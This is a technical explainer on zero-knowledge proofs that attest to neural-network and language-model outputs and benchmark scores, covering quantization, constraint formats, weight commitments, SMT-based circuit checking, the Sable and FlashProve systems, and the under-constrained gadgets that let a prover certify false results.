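# Verifying zero-knowledge circuits that attest to AI models, and what SMT solvers can establish

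## What a zero-knowledge proof about a model proves

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The method suits machine learning because a model's owner usually wants to keep its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) private, while customers, auditors and regulators want evidence of what the model does. The owner can prove that a given answer came from a given model, or that the model reached a given score on a test set, without revealing the weights. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides the field into proofs about training, testing and inference (running a finished model on an input). An attestation consists of a proof and the exact public statement it supports.

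*ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from bank supervision. It used real US mortgage applications from 2022 to attest the difference in a credit model's approval rates between demographic groups. Covering 32,768 applications took 32 proofs at under four seconds each, and an examiner could check all of them without seeing the model.

The proof system works on a long list of polynomial equations, not on the neural network itself. A valid proof establishes that the prover knows numbers that solve those equations. The cryptography cannot establish that solving them amounts to running the model, so that has to be checked separately.

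### From trained network to verdict

Gold, Freiberg and colleagues (2025), in *JSTprove*, present an open-source toolkit that covers the whole route, with measurements at each stage. One of their test cases is a small convolutional network (a standard design for images) with 405,738 parameters. On a laptop it went through these steps:

1. The starting point is the trained network, whose weights are floating-point numbers such as 0.7 or −1.3.
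2. The toolkit rounds the numbers to integers and replaces each operation by an integer one. The result is the integer model function, which stays close to the original network but is a different function.
3. A compiler goes through the integer function layer by layer and writes out equations for every step. This took just under four minutes.
4. The compiler's output is the constraint system, or circuit: about 5.4 million constraints, in a file of roughly 1.1 gigabytes.
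5. The prover runs the integer function on an input and records every intermediate value. This record is the witness, and it filled 256 megabytes.
6. From the circuit and the witness, the prover computes the proof. That took 15 seconds, and the proof came to about 0.2 megabytes.
7. The verifier checks the proof, in nine seconds here, and accepts or rejects.

*SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security bugs in such systems, describes the cryptographic end of this chain as three algorithms. Setup turns the constraint system into a proving key and a verification key. Prove takes the proving key, the public values and the witness, and returns a proof. Verify takes the verification key, the public values and the proof, and returns 1 or 0. The trained network, the integer function and the compiler are not inputs to Verify, so if the verification key was made from the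 wrong circuit, Verify checks the proof against that circuit and cannot detect the mistake.

### Arithmetic modulo a prime

The equations are over a prime field, the integers from 0 to p−1 with addition and multiplication modulo a prime p. Real systems commonly use primes of 64 to 256 bits, according to *An Effective Orchestral Approach to Satisfiability Modulo Prime Fields* (2026), a paper on solvers for such equations. A prime of p = 101 is large enough for examples.

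| Term | Meaning | Example with p = 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime field | The integers 0 to p−1, with arithmetic modulo p | 60 + 50 = 9, because 110 − 101 = 9 |
| Constraint | An equation that the variables must satisfy | x·y − v = 0 |
| Witness | A value for every variable, supplied by the prover | x = 10, y = 5, v = 50 |
| Gadget | A reusable piece of circuit for one operation | Division by 8 turns v = 50 into quotient q = 6 and remainder r = 2 |
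| Range check | A constraint that forces a variable into an interval | With 0 ≤ r ≤ 7, r = 2 passes and r = 10 fails |
| Lookup | A constraint that forces a value or tuple to appear in a fixed table | A table for ReLU holds (−3, 0) and (4, 4), so (−3, 4) fails |

ReLU, in the last row, is the most common nonlinear step in simple networks. It replaces a negative number with zero and leaves a positive number unchanged. The −3 in that row is the field element 98, since 98 + 3 = 101, which equals 0 in this field. Circuit designers usually read the upper half of the field as negative numbers, so its elements stand for the integers from −50 to 50.

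Division and comparison work differently in a finite field than in ordinary arithmetic. Modulo 101, half of 7 is 54, because 2 · 54 = 108 = 7, whereas a program dividing integers would return 3 with remainder 1. Finite fields also have no order compatible with their arithmetic, as Hader and Ozdemir explain in *An SMT-LIB Theory of Finite Fields* (2024), so a single field operation cannot test whether r is less than 8.

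A range check therefore has to build the comparison out of equations, which Gold and colleagues do with bits. To force r into the interval from 0 to 7, the prover supplies three more values, b₀, b₁ and b₂. The circuit requires that bᵢ(bᵢ − 1) = 0 for each of them, which only 0 and 1 satisfy, and that r = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂. For r = 2, the bits are 0, 1, 0. For r = 10, no three bits satisfy the last equation. Signed intervals work the same way after a shift. To check that a number lies between −8 and 7, the circuit adds 8 and checks that the result lies between 0 and 15.

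A circuit can encode ReLU with two range checks and one equation. For input c and output z, the range checks require z ≥ 0 and z − c ≥ 0, and the equation z(z − c) = 0 leaves only z = 0 and z = c. If c = −3, the first range check rules out z = −3, so z must be 0, and if c = 4, the second rules out z = 0, so z must be 4.

### Why the weights become integers

The elements of a prime field are integers modulo a prime, so every weight, input and intermediate value must first be converted to an integer. The usual method is fixed-point quantization, which uses a scale exponent s and represents the real number x by ⌊x · 2ˢ⌋, or x multiplied by 2ˢ and rounded down. With s = 3, the multiplier is 8, so 1.3 becomes 10 (from 10.4) and 0.7 becomes 5 (from 5.6).

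Multiplying these gives 50, but at a scale of 64 instead of 8, because each factor was scaled by 8. Without rescaling, the scale would grow with every layer. At s = 16, it would reach 2²⁵⁶ after fifteen layers, which is the full width of the larger fields in use. So the circuit rescales after multiplying. It divides 50 by 8, keeps the quotient 6 and discards the remainder 2.

The quotient 6 represents 0.75. The true product of 1.3 and 0.7 is 0.91, which would have become 7 if scaled and rounded directly. A larger s reduces this discrepancy but doesn't eliminate it. When checking a circuit, the correct output of this step is still 6, because that is the result of the integer model function. One can measure how accurately that function approximates the original network by running both on test data, but whether the circuit forces the output to be 6 is a question of logic.

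Quantized values and their products must also fit within the field's range. The product 50 just fits in the range −50 to 50, but factors of 10 and 6 would give 60, which wraps around to −41. Gold and colleagues warn that the designer must choose the scale and the permitted ranges to prevent this. A 256-bit field has ample room, but the circuit needs range checks to stop a dishonest prover from using values that wrap around.

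### One multiplication in two formats

Most constraint systems used in practice have one of two formats. The older is R1CS (rank-1 constraint system). Segev (2025) defines it by three matrices A, B and C and a witness vector z that must satisfy Az ∘ Bz = Cz, where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each row of the matrices requires that one weighted sum of the variables times another equals a third.

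Take the multiplication above, with its rescaling. The witness vector is z = (1, x, y, v, q, r) = (1, 10, 5, 50, 6, 2), where the leading 1 lets equations include constants. Two rows express the arithmetic:

- x · y = v, which reads 10 · 5 = 50. Here the row of A picks out x, the row of B picks out y and the row of C picks out v.
- (8q + r) · 1 = v, which reads (48 + 2) · 1 = 50.

Both q and r need range checks to confirm that they lie between 0 and 7. R1CS has no lookup tables, so each check needs three rows to constrain three new variables to be bits and a fourth to add them up. With these checks, 8q + r takes each value from 0 to 63 exactly once, without wrap-around, so q = 6 and r = 2 is the only solution for v = 50.

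The other format, PLONKish, takes its name from a proof system called PLONK. Zcash's *PLONKish Arithmetization* describes a circuit of this kind as a rectangular table. Fixed columns belong to the circuit, advice columns hold the witness, and instance columns usually hold public inputs. One general-purpose equation applies to every row:

q_L·a + q_R·b + q_O·c + q_M·a·b + q_C = 0

The five q's are fixed numbers that select what the row does, and a, b and c are witness cells. (They have nothing to do with the quotient q.) The same computation takes two rows:

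| Row | q_L | q_R | q_O | q_M | q_C | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 50 |

Row 1 is the constraint 10 · 5 − 50 = 0, and row 2 is 8 · 6 + 2 − 50 = 0. These constraints don't force the two 50s to be equal, so the circuit adds a copy constraint that equates their cells. Without it, a prover could multiply correctly in the first row and rescale a different number in the second. Two lookups into a table of the numbers 0 to 7 replace the eight rows that R1CS needed for its range checks.

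That saving matters for neural networks, which use many rescalings and nonlinear functions. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* that this is why general-purpose frameworks target PLONKish. They studied two of these frameworks, ezkl and zkml, and the largest circuit in their study had 25.3 million constraints.

### Committing to hidden weights

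*TeleSparse* (Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson, 2025) uses the typical arrangement, in which the verifier knows the architecture f, the input X and the output y, while the weights W stay private. The proof shows that the prover has some weights for which y = f(X; W). This alone is very weak evidence, because a prover who may choose the weights after seeing the input can produce almost any output, for instance by adjusting the last layer's biases.

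The owner closes that gap by publishing a commitment, a short value c computed from the weights. Every later proof must be about those weights. The commitment scheme must be binding, so that the owner cannot later claim c came from different weights, and hiding, so that c reveals nothing about the weights.

*ServeGuard* (2026), a scheme for certifying properties of an adapter (a small set of add-on weights), does this with a hash function, which condenses data into a short digest. The circuit hashes the private weights and exposes the digest as a public value, so a single verification covers both the certified property and the identity of the adapter. Binding depends on collision resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest. A hash of the weights alone would not ensure hiding, because anyone who suspected that the weights were a published model could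 hash that model and compare digests. *ServeGuard* therefore hashes the weights together with a long random number, called the salt.

A commitment's hiding and binding guarantees can differ in strength. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how someone trained a large language model, commits to the weights and to every activation (intermediate value). Its commitments are perfectly hiding, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power could learn nothing from them, but they are binding only against a prover with realistic computing resources (computational binding).

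Some systems do without a separate commitment. Uddin and colleagues designed a separate commitment for their bank attestations but did not build it. In their implementation, the weights are constants inside the circuit, and the pair of keys from the setup identifies the model. A retrained model therefore needs new keys, and the examiner must have some reason to believe that the verification key came from the model the bank named.

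### A valid proof of a faulty circuit

"Soundness" refers to two guarantees, either of which can fail while the other holds. Proof-system soundness means that a prover without a witness satisfying the circuit's constraints can convince the verifier only with negligible probability, whether or not those constraints correctly encode the intended computation. Circuit soundness means that every witness satisfying the constraints corresponds to a correct run of that computation.

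Suppose the designer of the rescaling gadget checks the range of the remainder but forgets to check the range of the quotient. Then q = 82 and r = 0 also satisfy the equation, because 8 · 82 = 656 = 50 modulo 101. Read as a signed number, 82 is −19, which represents −2.375 at a scale of 8. A prover can now obtain a valid proof that 1.3 times 0.7 is −2.375. The proof system has still worked correctly, because the prover claimed only to know a solution to the equations and does know one.

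The toolkit's own software would have computed q = 6, but it runs on the prover's machine, and a dishonest prover can write any numbers into the witness. Only the constraints can rule out wrong values. Xue and colleagues therefore treat the protocol's cryptographic soundness as a separate matter and ask which witnesses the circuit admits.

Reported bugs are mostly in the circuits. Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 vulnerabilities from audits, disclosures and bug trackers between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 99 were in circuits, and 95 of those were missing or inadequate constraints. Another 23 were in the implementation of the proof system, and 17 of those would have let a prover prove a false statement. The sample comes largely from audits of blockchain projects, so it is weak evidence of how often neural-network circuits are wrong, but it is a reason not to assume that either the circuit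 or the cryptographic code is safe.

### What an SMT solver answers

The forgotten range check was easy to spot in a gadget with two equations. In a larger gadget, it helps to search for bad witnesses with a program such as an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver. The solver takes a logical formula over some kind of arithmetic and tries to determine whether any values of the variables make it true. If it returns "satisfiable", it can supply such values. If it returns "unsatisfiable", no such values exist anywhere in the field, which is a much stronger result than any number of passed tests. It may also stop without a result or run out of time.

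Hader and Ozdemir give a small input of this kind, over the field with five elements:

- x₁ · x₂ = x₁ + x₂
- 1/x₁ = x₀
- x₂ − x₀ = 1

This system can be shown to be unsatisfiable by hand. The third equation gives x₂ = 1 + x₀. Substituting that into the first gives x₁ + x₁x₀ = x₁ + 1 + x₀, and since x₁x₀ = 1 by the second equation, x₀ must be 0, which is not the reciprocal of anything. The system is still unsatisfiable under the convention that 1/0 counts as 0, because the first equation then becomes 0 = 1. Without the third equation, a solver could return "satisfiable" with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 2, x₀ = 3. Two established solvers, cvc5 and Yices, handle prime fields directly.

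To check a circuit, an engineer uses an SMT solver to search for a witness that satisfies every constraint but gives a wrong output. For the faulty rescaling gadget, the solver could return q = 82 and r = 0. For the repaired gadget, it should return "unsatisfiable". This check assumes solver soundness, meaning that both kinds of result are always correct.

### Three things called completeness

A circuit is complete if every correct run of the intended computation has a witness it accepts. Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of security tools for zero-knowledge proofs, describe incomplete circuits as having constraints so strict that they reject honest runs. In a neural network, this could happen when an unusual input pushes an activation outside the range of the lookup table for the next function. Uddin and colleagues had a similar problem when proving failed because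 of an outlier in the mortgage data, a placeholder code that had been treated as a real value. Kolozyan and colleagues consider soundness failures more dangerous because they let an attacker prove falsehoods, while an incomplete circuit prevents an honest owner from proving something true.

Completeness must be checked separately, because a soundness query cannot detect an incomplete circuit. For example, a circuit containing the constraint 1 = 0 would accept no witness. A solver searching for a bad witness would correctly return "unsatisfiable", and the circuit would be sound even though it could not be used to prove anything.

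Protocol completeness is a property of the proof system. It guarantees that an honest prover who has a valid witness can always convince the verifier. It doesn't guarantee that every honest run has a valid witness, because that depends on the circuit.

Solver completeness means that the checking tool always reaches a verdict in principle. This is attainable for prime fields because there are finitely many assignments to try. *Formally Verifying Noir Zero Knowledge Programs with NAVe* (2026), which describes a checker for a circuit-writing language, contrasts this with equations over the ordinary integers, where multiplying variables makes the problem undecidable in general. In practice, three variables in a 256-bit field already allow about 2⁷⁶⁸ assignments, so solvers rely on algebra instead of enumeration. *An Effective Orchestral Approach to Satisfiability Modulo Prime Fields* describes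 a solver that combines several modules that trade completeness against speed. If a solver runs out of time, the engineer still doesn't know whether the circuit is sound.

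## Stating exactly what is attested

Finding a missing constraint requires knowing what the constraints are supposed to enforce, so the first task is to write out the full public statement before opening the circuit. "Our model scores 81% on an exam benchmark" is too loose, because it doesn't specify which weights the company used or who marked the answers.

### The fields of a benchmark statement

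Suppose a company wants to prove that its language model answers 812 of 1,000 exam questions correctly, without revealing the weights. A statement precise enough to judge a circuit against needs six fields:

| Field | What it fixes | What the company could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight commitment c | The weights | Pick weights to suit the questions |
| Dataset commitment d | The questions and reference answers | Drop the questions the model gets wrong |
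| Integer model function F | The architecture, rounding, lookup tables and rules for generating text | Change the computation and keep the weights |
| Scoring rule S | How an answer earns a point | Accept nearly right answers |
| Claimed score s | The number 812 | Quote a different number later |
| Sampling seed r | The random choices made during generation | Rerun the test until it goes well |

The claim is then that the company knows weights W and a salt ρ that satisfy four conditions:

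- c = Commit(W, ρ)
- d = Hash(D), where D is the list of questions and reference answers (x₁, a₁), …, (x₁₀₀₀, a₁₀₀₀)
- yᵢ = F(W, xᵢ, rᵢ) for every i, where rᵢ comes from the seed r and the question number i
- s = S(y₁, a₁) + … + S(y₁₀₀₀, a₁₀₀₀)

The score is a count to avoid division. If the test is public, the verifier can hash it and compare the result with d. If the test is secret, D is a private value, like W, and the verifier has to trust whoever published d.

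The verifier feeds c, d, r and s into the check as public numbers. F and S reach the verifier only through the verification key, and a key that comes from the company could encode any F and S. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving the output of language models, addresses this by adding a digest of every constant outside the weights, including the lookup tables, which a registry publishes with the weight commitment. Solberg says the server must never supply either value, because a server that supplied the digest could choose the tables. A doctored table would change the model's answers without changing the weight commitment. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute both values from the published model and the conversion program.

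The seed matters because language models usually pick each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a list of likely ones. A model that gets each of the 1,000 questions right with probability 0.8 averages 800 but reaches 812 or more in nearly one run in five. The best score in 100 runs would average about 832. In Sable, the seed is a hash of a random number from the client (the nonce), the weight commitment, the prompt and the decoding policy, which sets the temperature and the maximum length. The client should send the nonce only after the company has published c. Otherwise the company could keep drawing new salts, each of which gives a new c and so a new seed, until it found a favorable seed. A server can also refuse to answer until it receives a nonce that gives a favorable seed, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

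Sable's integer function has no defined output when an intermediate value leaves its permitted range, so an honest prover has to abort. Counting these questions as wrong answers prevents a company from excluding any question it would rather not prove by claiming that a value went out of range. An outsider can check such a claim by rerunning the function on that input, but only if the weights are public.

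### From single predictions to a score

People proposed auditing accuracy with such proofs before there were systems for large language models. In *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) built the first circuit for a model that classifies full-resolution photographs from ImageNet, a standard image benchmark. The model's five best guesses included the right label 79% of the time, and an ordinary computer could verify a proof in ten seconds. The owner could hide the weights, the inputs or both, and commit to whatever stayed hidden.

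Kang and colleagues then designed protocols that combined proofs with economic incentives to verify a model's accuracy. The properties they wanted to guarantee could be probabilistic, for instance that a model has 80% accuracy with 95% probability. A circuit can establish that a model answered 812 out of 1,000 questions correctly, but estimating its accuracy on questions in general requires statistical inference from a fair sample of them.

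South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, turned the idea into a general procedure, using the ezkl toolkit:

1. The provider uses the toolkit to turn the model into a circuit and a pair of keys.
2. The provider runs the model on the test set in the ordinary way and keeps the inputs and outputs.
3. For each example, the provider generates a proof that exposes the output and a hash of the weights, H(W).
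4. The provider packages the proofs into one attestation.

The proofs can be packaged in several ways, which differ in where the scoring happens. The simplest is to publish all the proofs in a bundle. Verifiers check that H(W) is the same throughout, then do the scoring themselves. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the bundle was less than 100 megabytes. Verifiers can also use the bundle to answer questions that the provider didn't think of or didn't want to ask. South and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, where good overall accuracy can hide much better results on white and male faces. But the bundle reveals every output, and a competitor could train a copycat model on them.

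Alternatively, a further circuit can check all the proofs, compare the outputs with the reference answers and reveal only the accuracy. This keeps the outputs private, but the scoring rule is now part of a circuit and someone has to audit it too. The circuit also has to be rewritten for each type of benchmark. HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, is hard to handle this way because marking an answer means running the code the model wrote. A third option merges the proofs into one but still reveals all the outputs. South and colleagues see little use for it outside blockchains.

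Their experiments also show how easily the attested function can be only part of the model. One test model generates images and has a random step in the middle that is awkward to prove, so they proved only the second half, the decoder, which turns a given internal point into the finished image. That attestation is valid, but a statement that named the whole model would be wrong.

For a published research result, South and colleagues want to establish that a model with the stated score exists. This is useful against invented numbers, but it does not show which model the provider's customers are using. South and colleagues treat that as a separate problem.

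### What the largest systems prove

The models in that work were small. Two systems from 2026 prove the output of models that people actually use. Sable covers Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which covers Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for any one token. The FlashProve figures below come from Solberg's comparison and Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

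| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| What one proof covers | A whole reply, including where it stops | By default, one token: the most likely successor of a given text |
| Random sampling | Checked against the seed | Not checked |
| Longest text | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| Proving speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, or about 44 per second | About 110 tokens per second |
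| Proof size | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Verification | 19 seconds on one processor core | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 on one |
| Proving time relative to ordinary inference | 41 to 50 times | 72 to 94 times |

The ratios in the last row have different baselines. Solberg compared Sable with software that runs the same integer function, while the FlashProve team compared their system with vLLM, a widely used serving program, running Maverick in an 8-bit floating-point format. Both systems are far faster than those of a few years ago. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the older zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one inference by a 7-billion-parameter model. Solberg puts Sable's advantage over zkLLM at 40 to 64 times per parameter and token.

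The first two rows of the table matter more than the speeds. Anthropic describes the goal as letting a provider "prove that each response was produced by that model". By Solberg's account, FlashProve's default setting proves less. It takes a window of text and checks only the token that the model rates most likely to come next. That would suit a multiple-choice test with single-letter answers, but a 300-token reply would need 300 such proofs. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser criterion. Neither setting checks sampling or detects whether the server cut the reply short. Sable rules out such truncation by including the stopping rule in the statement it proves, so a reply must end with a stop token or reach the agreed maximum length. Solberg is describing a rival system, but FlashProve's code is public, so the account can be checked. Anyone who relies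 on a FlashProve proof should find out which setting produced it.

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a small random part of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct all of them, so for now Sable is a tool for auditing models whose weights are already public. FlashProve does hide the weights, but only for a limited number of proofs. One commitment takes 39 minutes to compute and covers at most 688,127 batches, or roughly 16 million requests at 24 requests per batch.

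Neither system proves a benchmark score directly. With Sable, an auditor could collect one proof per question and grade the replies, as in the bundle that South and colleagues describe. If each of the 1,000 questions took 4,096 tokens, proving them one at a time would take about 26 hours on one GPU and cost around $64, at Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per request. The proofs would fill about 130 gigabytes, and checking them would take one processor core more than five hours. That is practical for an audit before a model's release, but not for a customer who wants to check a score on a phone.

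*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims for a broader statement that would also cover the numerical precision, the hidden prompt and the amount of hidden reasoning. The provider would keep its existing serving software, with floating-point arithmetic and random sampling, rather than serve an integer function. Full proofs are still at a much smaller scale, and one for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

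### True proofs and misleading scores

Even if every field is filled in and the circuit is flawless, a reader can draw the wrong conclusion from the result. The most basic problem is that F is not the model the company trained. In Sable, F uses 8-bit weights and replaces functions such as the exponential with tables. Solberg proves that its equations can never wrap around, so the proof is about F. But when Solberg ran F and the original Qwen2.5-32B on the same Wikipedia text, the two models agreed on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher for F. About a third of this increase came from rounding to 8 bits in the attention step, where the model computes which earlier tokens are relevant.

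Agreement of 86.3% per token is low for a long reply, because one different token can change everything after it. If disagreements were independent, the two versions would produce the same first 20 tokens only about 5% of the time. Disagreements probably cluster where the model is nearly undecided, so some replies would match for longer. Even so, a Sable proof is not evidence that the original model would have written the same text.

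Scores change much less in the conversion, since many different wordings lead to the same answer. On two newer Qwen3 models, F scored within 1.6 percentage points of the original on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the running example, a gap of 1.6 points would be 16 questions, so a proved score of 812 could belong to an original model that scores anywhere from 796 to 828. That is enough to reverse a close ranking. FlashProve also departs from the 16-bit model, with a different most likely token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Solberg did not find FlashProve results on task benchmarks such as MMLU.

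Sable's sampling step rounds very small probabilities to zero, so F can never produce a token that is more than about 8,000 times less likely than the most likely one. The original model can produce such tokens, though rarely. A safety test that generates a huge number of replies to look for rare harmful ones could therefore miss some that only the original model can give, and the proof of a clean result would still be valid. Sable's statement does not refer to the original model, and Solberg says a provider has to report the accuracy gap separately.

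A company can mislead more easily through its choice of test set. If its model got 812 questions right, it could commit to a dataset of just those 812 and prove a score of 100%. It could also run ten benchmarks and publish the proof for the best one. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) points out that audits already suffer from selective reporting, because auditors depend on documents the developer provides. A proof makes each published number reliable, but the company still selects the test data and the results to publish. The remedy is for someone else to choose the dataset and announce in advance which tests will count.

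Contamination is harder to deal with. If the exam questions and their answers were in the training data, the model may have memorised them. It still scores 812, and no check of the circuit can find anything wrong, because F ran correctly on the right questions. It helps if the company publishes c before an auditor writes or draws questions that have never been public. The model cannot have memorised questions that did not exist when its weights were fixed. This order is impossible for an old public benchmark, where a proof adds very little to the company's word that it kept the questions out of training.

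Finally, the company might prove the score with one model and serve another. Pogorelec notes that an outside evaluator cannot confirm that the model it tested is the one customers get. South and colleagues propose letting customers challenge an answer by demanding a proof that it came from weights with the same H(W) as the attested benchmark. The provider can send answers immediately and prove them later, so customers don't have to wait, and most answers never need a proof. If a provider used a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, 60 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of catching it, provided that the cheaper model's answers were recognisably different.

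Challenges work only if the provider serves F. An honest company that proves its benchmark with F but serves the faster floating-point original would fail many challenges, because the two produce different text. South and colleagues allow for small numerical differences, which is reasonable for a model that outputs a probability but not for one that outputs sentences. Solberg solves this by serving F itself and accepting the loss in accuracy. The prompt must also match. A company could run the benchmark with careful instructions that its customers' requests never include, or add hidden instructions to those requests. Sable's verifier therefore requires the entire token sequence, including any system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model), and rejects a proof for a sequence whose beginning is hidden.

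### Evidence without a cryptographic proof

Other methods can show which model ran with less computation, but each requires the verifier to trust something else. With trusted hardware, a chip attests to the code it ran, so the verifier must trust the chip's design and manufacturer. With re-execution, another party with the weights repeats the computation. The verifier must trust that party to be honest, and the computation must be repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that repeatability isn't guaranteed, since services return different answers to the same question even at temperature 0, where a model always takes the most likely token. *VeriLLM* (2025) reduces the computation by rerunning only randomly chosen positions, and one honest checker is enough to expose cheating. Activation fingerprints are compact records of a model's intermediate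 values. *TOPLOC* (Ong and colleagues) needs only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and checking takes much less time than the original inference. But the checker needs the weights, and the evidence is statistical, based on experiments in which the fingerprints distinguished different models and settings.

If a company won't share its weights with anyone, outsiders can do little with re-execution or fingerprints, so they have to rely on trusted hardware or cryptographic proof. A verifier who uses a proof doesn't have to trust a chip or its maker, but does have to trust that the circuit enforces the statement being proved.

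## How a model circuit can certify a false result

Rescaling is a natural place to look for bad witnesses that a circuit accepts. A neural network rescales in every layer, so a fault in the rescaling gadget appears throughout the circuit.

### One division with different checks

Take the gadget v = 8q + r in the field with p = 101, and let v = 45. Dividing 45 by 8 gives 5 with remainder 5, so the honest witness is (q, r) = (5, 5). The range checks determine what else the circuit accepts:

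| Check on r | Check on q | Accepted witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 11 | Twelve for v = 45, including (0, 45) |
| 0 to 7 | None | Eight for v = 45, including (43, 4) |
| 0 to 7 | 0 to 12 | One for v = 45, but two each for v = 0, 1 and 2 |
| 0 to 7 | 0 to 11 | At most one for every v |

If nothing limits r, the prover can pick any permitted quotient and choose r to make the equation hold. The pair (0, 45) passes because 8 · 0 + 45 = 45, even though dividing 45 by 8 gives a quotient of 5 and a remainder of 5.

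If the circuit checks r but not q, each of the eight possible remainders has exactly one matching quotient, because 8 has an inverse in the field (8 · 38 = 304 = 1). For v = 45, these are:

| r | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | 94 | 56 | 18 | 81 | 43 | 5 | 68 | 30 |

Only r = 5 gives the correct quotient. The pair (43, 4) gives 8 · 43 + 4 = 348, which is 45 + 3 · 101. The equation is false over the integers but holds in the field because of wrap-around.

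To rule out every forgery, the circuit has to keep 8q + r below 101. With q below 12 and r below 8, the largest total is 95, and each total comes from only one pair (q, r). Allowing q = 12 raises the maximum to 103, and the totals 101, 102 and 103 wrap around to 0, 1 and 2. For example, v = 0 has two witnesses, (0, 0) and (12, 5). In general, a divisor B and quotients below Q are safe if B · Q is at most p. A tester could easily miss the error in the looser bound, since 98 of the 101 possible values of v have only one witness.

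The tighter bound reduces completeness. Values of v from 96 to 100 now have no witness, so an honest prover who reaches one of them cannot produce a proof. Negative numbers also need a shift, so the circuit can add 48 to v before dividing and subtract 6 from the quotient afterwards, which covers every v from −48 to 47.

### From a wrong quotient to a wrong answer

Suppose a network sorts loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". Its score for "approve" is 45 before rescaling, and its score for "refuse" is 9 after rescaling. The correct rescaled score for "approve" is 5, so the model refuses the loan. With the forged quotient of 43, "approve" wins by 43 to 9. All the equations hold, so the proof is valid, and it certifies an approval the model never gave. A company could use the same method to turn its model's wrong answers on a benchmark into right ones.

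A later check may happen to block one forgery but accept another, so the reviewer has to rule out every wrong witness. For example, a circuit can show that one score is at least as large as another by range-checking their difference. If it limits the difference to four bits, or 0 to 15, a forged quotient of 43 fails against a score of 9 because 43 − 9 = 34, but a forged quotient of 18 passes because 18 − 9 = 9.

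Cantina, a security company, describes a similar division fault in a circuit for proving the execution of Ethereum programs. The circuit required the remainder to be smaller than the number being divided, when it should have been smaller than the divisor. Dividing 101 by 10 could therefore give 9 with remainder 11 instead of 10 with remainder 1. (The 101 there is an ordinary integer and has nothing to do with the prime.)

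### Sums, tables and signs

Before a layer rescales, it multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products in an accumulator. This sum can wrap even if all the inputs are within their limits. With inputs and weights from 0 to 7, for example, 7 · 7 + 7 · 7 + 3 · 1 = 101, which is 0 in the field of 101 elements. A neuron that should respond strongly then appears inactive. To prevent this, the designer has to bound the whole sum as well as the inputs.

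The danger of wraparound is greater in small fields, which make proving faster. Solberg calculates that a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers can reach 2²⁹, while Sable's prime is about 2³¹. That bound holds only if the weights are 8-bit numbers. A commitment fixes the weights but doesn't limit their size, so without a range check a company could commit to oversized weights that make the sums exceed the prime and wrap around. The much larger primes of older systems such as zkLLM leave more room for valid values but don't replace the range checks.

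A circuit that checks an activation function against a lookup table must look up each input and output as a pair. If it looks them up separately, it can accept a wrong output. For ReLU, it would accept an output of 4 for an input of −3, because −3 appears among the table's inputs and 4 among its outputs, although the correct output is 0.

Very large models can also require more lookups than the lookup method can safely handle at once. LogUp, which Sable uses, compares sums in a field where adding any term p times gives zero, so a false entry that appears exactly p times leaves the sum unchanged. A proof for a 16,384-token text needs about 7 · 10¹¹ lookups, more than 300 times p, so Solberg splits them into batches of at most 2³⁰. The sums also need their own checks. An automated auditor from the company Axiom found a flaw in how stwo-cairo, a prover for Cairo programs, checked its lookup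 sums, and confirmed the flaw with a forged proof.

To handle signed numbers, a circuit can split a value into a sign and digits. Xue and colleagues give an example from ezkl, z = s · (d₁B + d₀), where s must be −1 or +1 and the digits must lie between 0 and B − 1. If the circuit doesn't check s, a prover working in the field with p = 101 can set s = 60 and claim that −3 has magnitude 5. The equation still holds because 60 · 5 = 300 ≡ 98 (mod 101), and 98 represents −3 in this field.

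The decomposition can also fail with every check in place. With B = 8, two digits can express magnitudes up to 63, but signed numbers in this field only range from −50 to 50. The element 56 therefore has two valid decompositions, as +56 (digits 7 and 0) and as −45 (digits 5 and 5). ReLU should replace −45 with 0, but a prover who declares it positive can pass it on unchanged. Every element from 38 to 63 is ambiguous. To prevent this, the largest magnitude the digits can express must not exceed (p − 1)/2.

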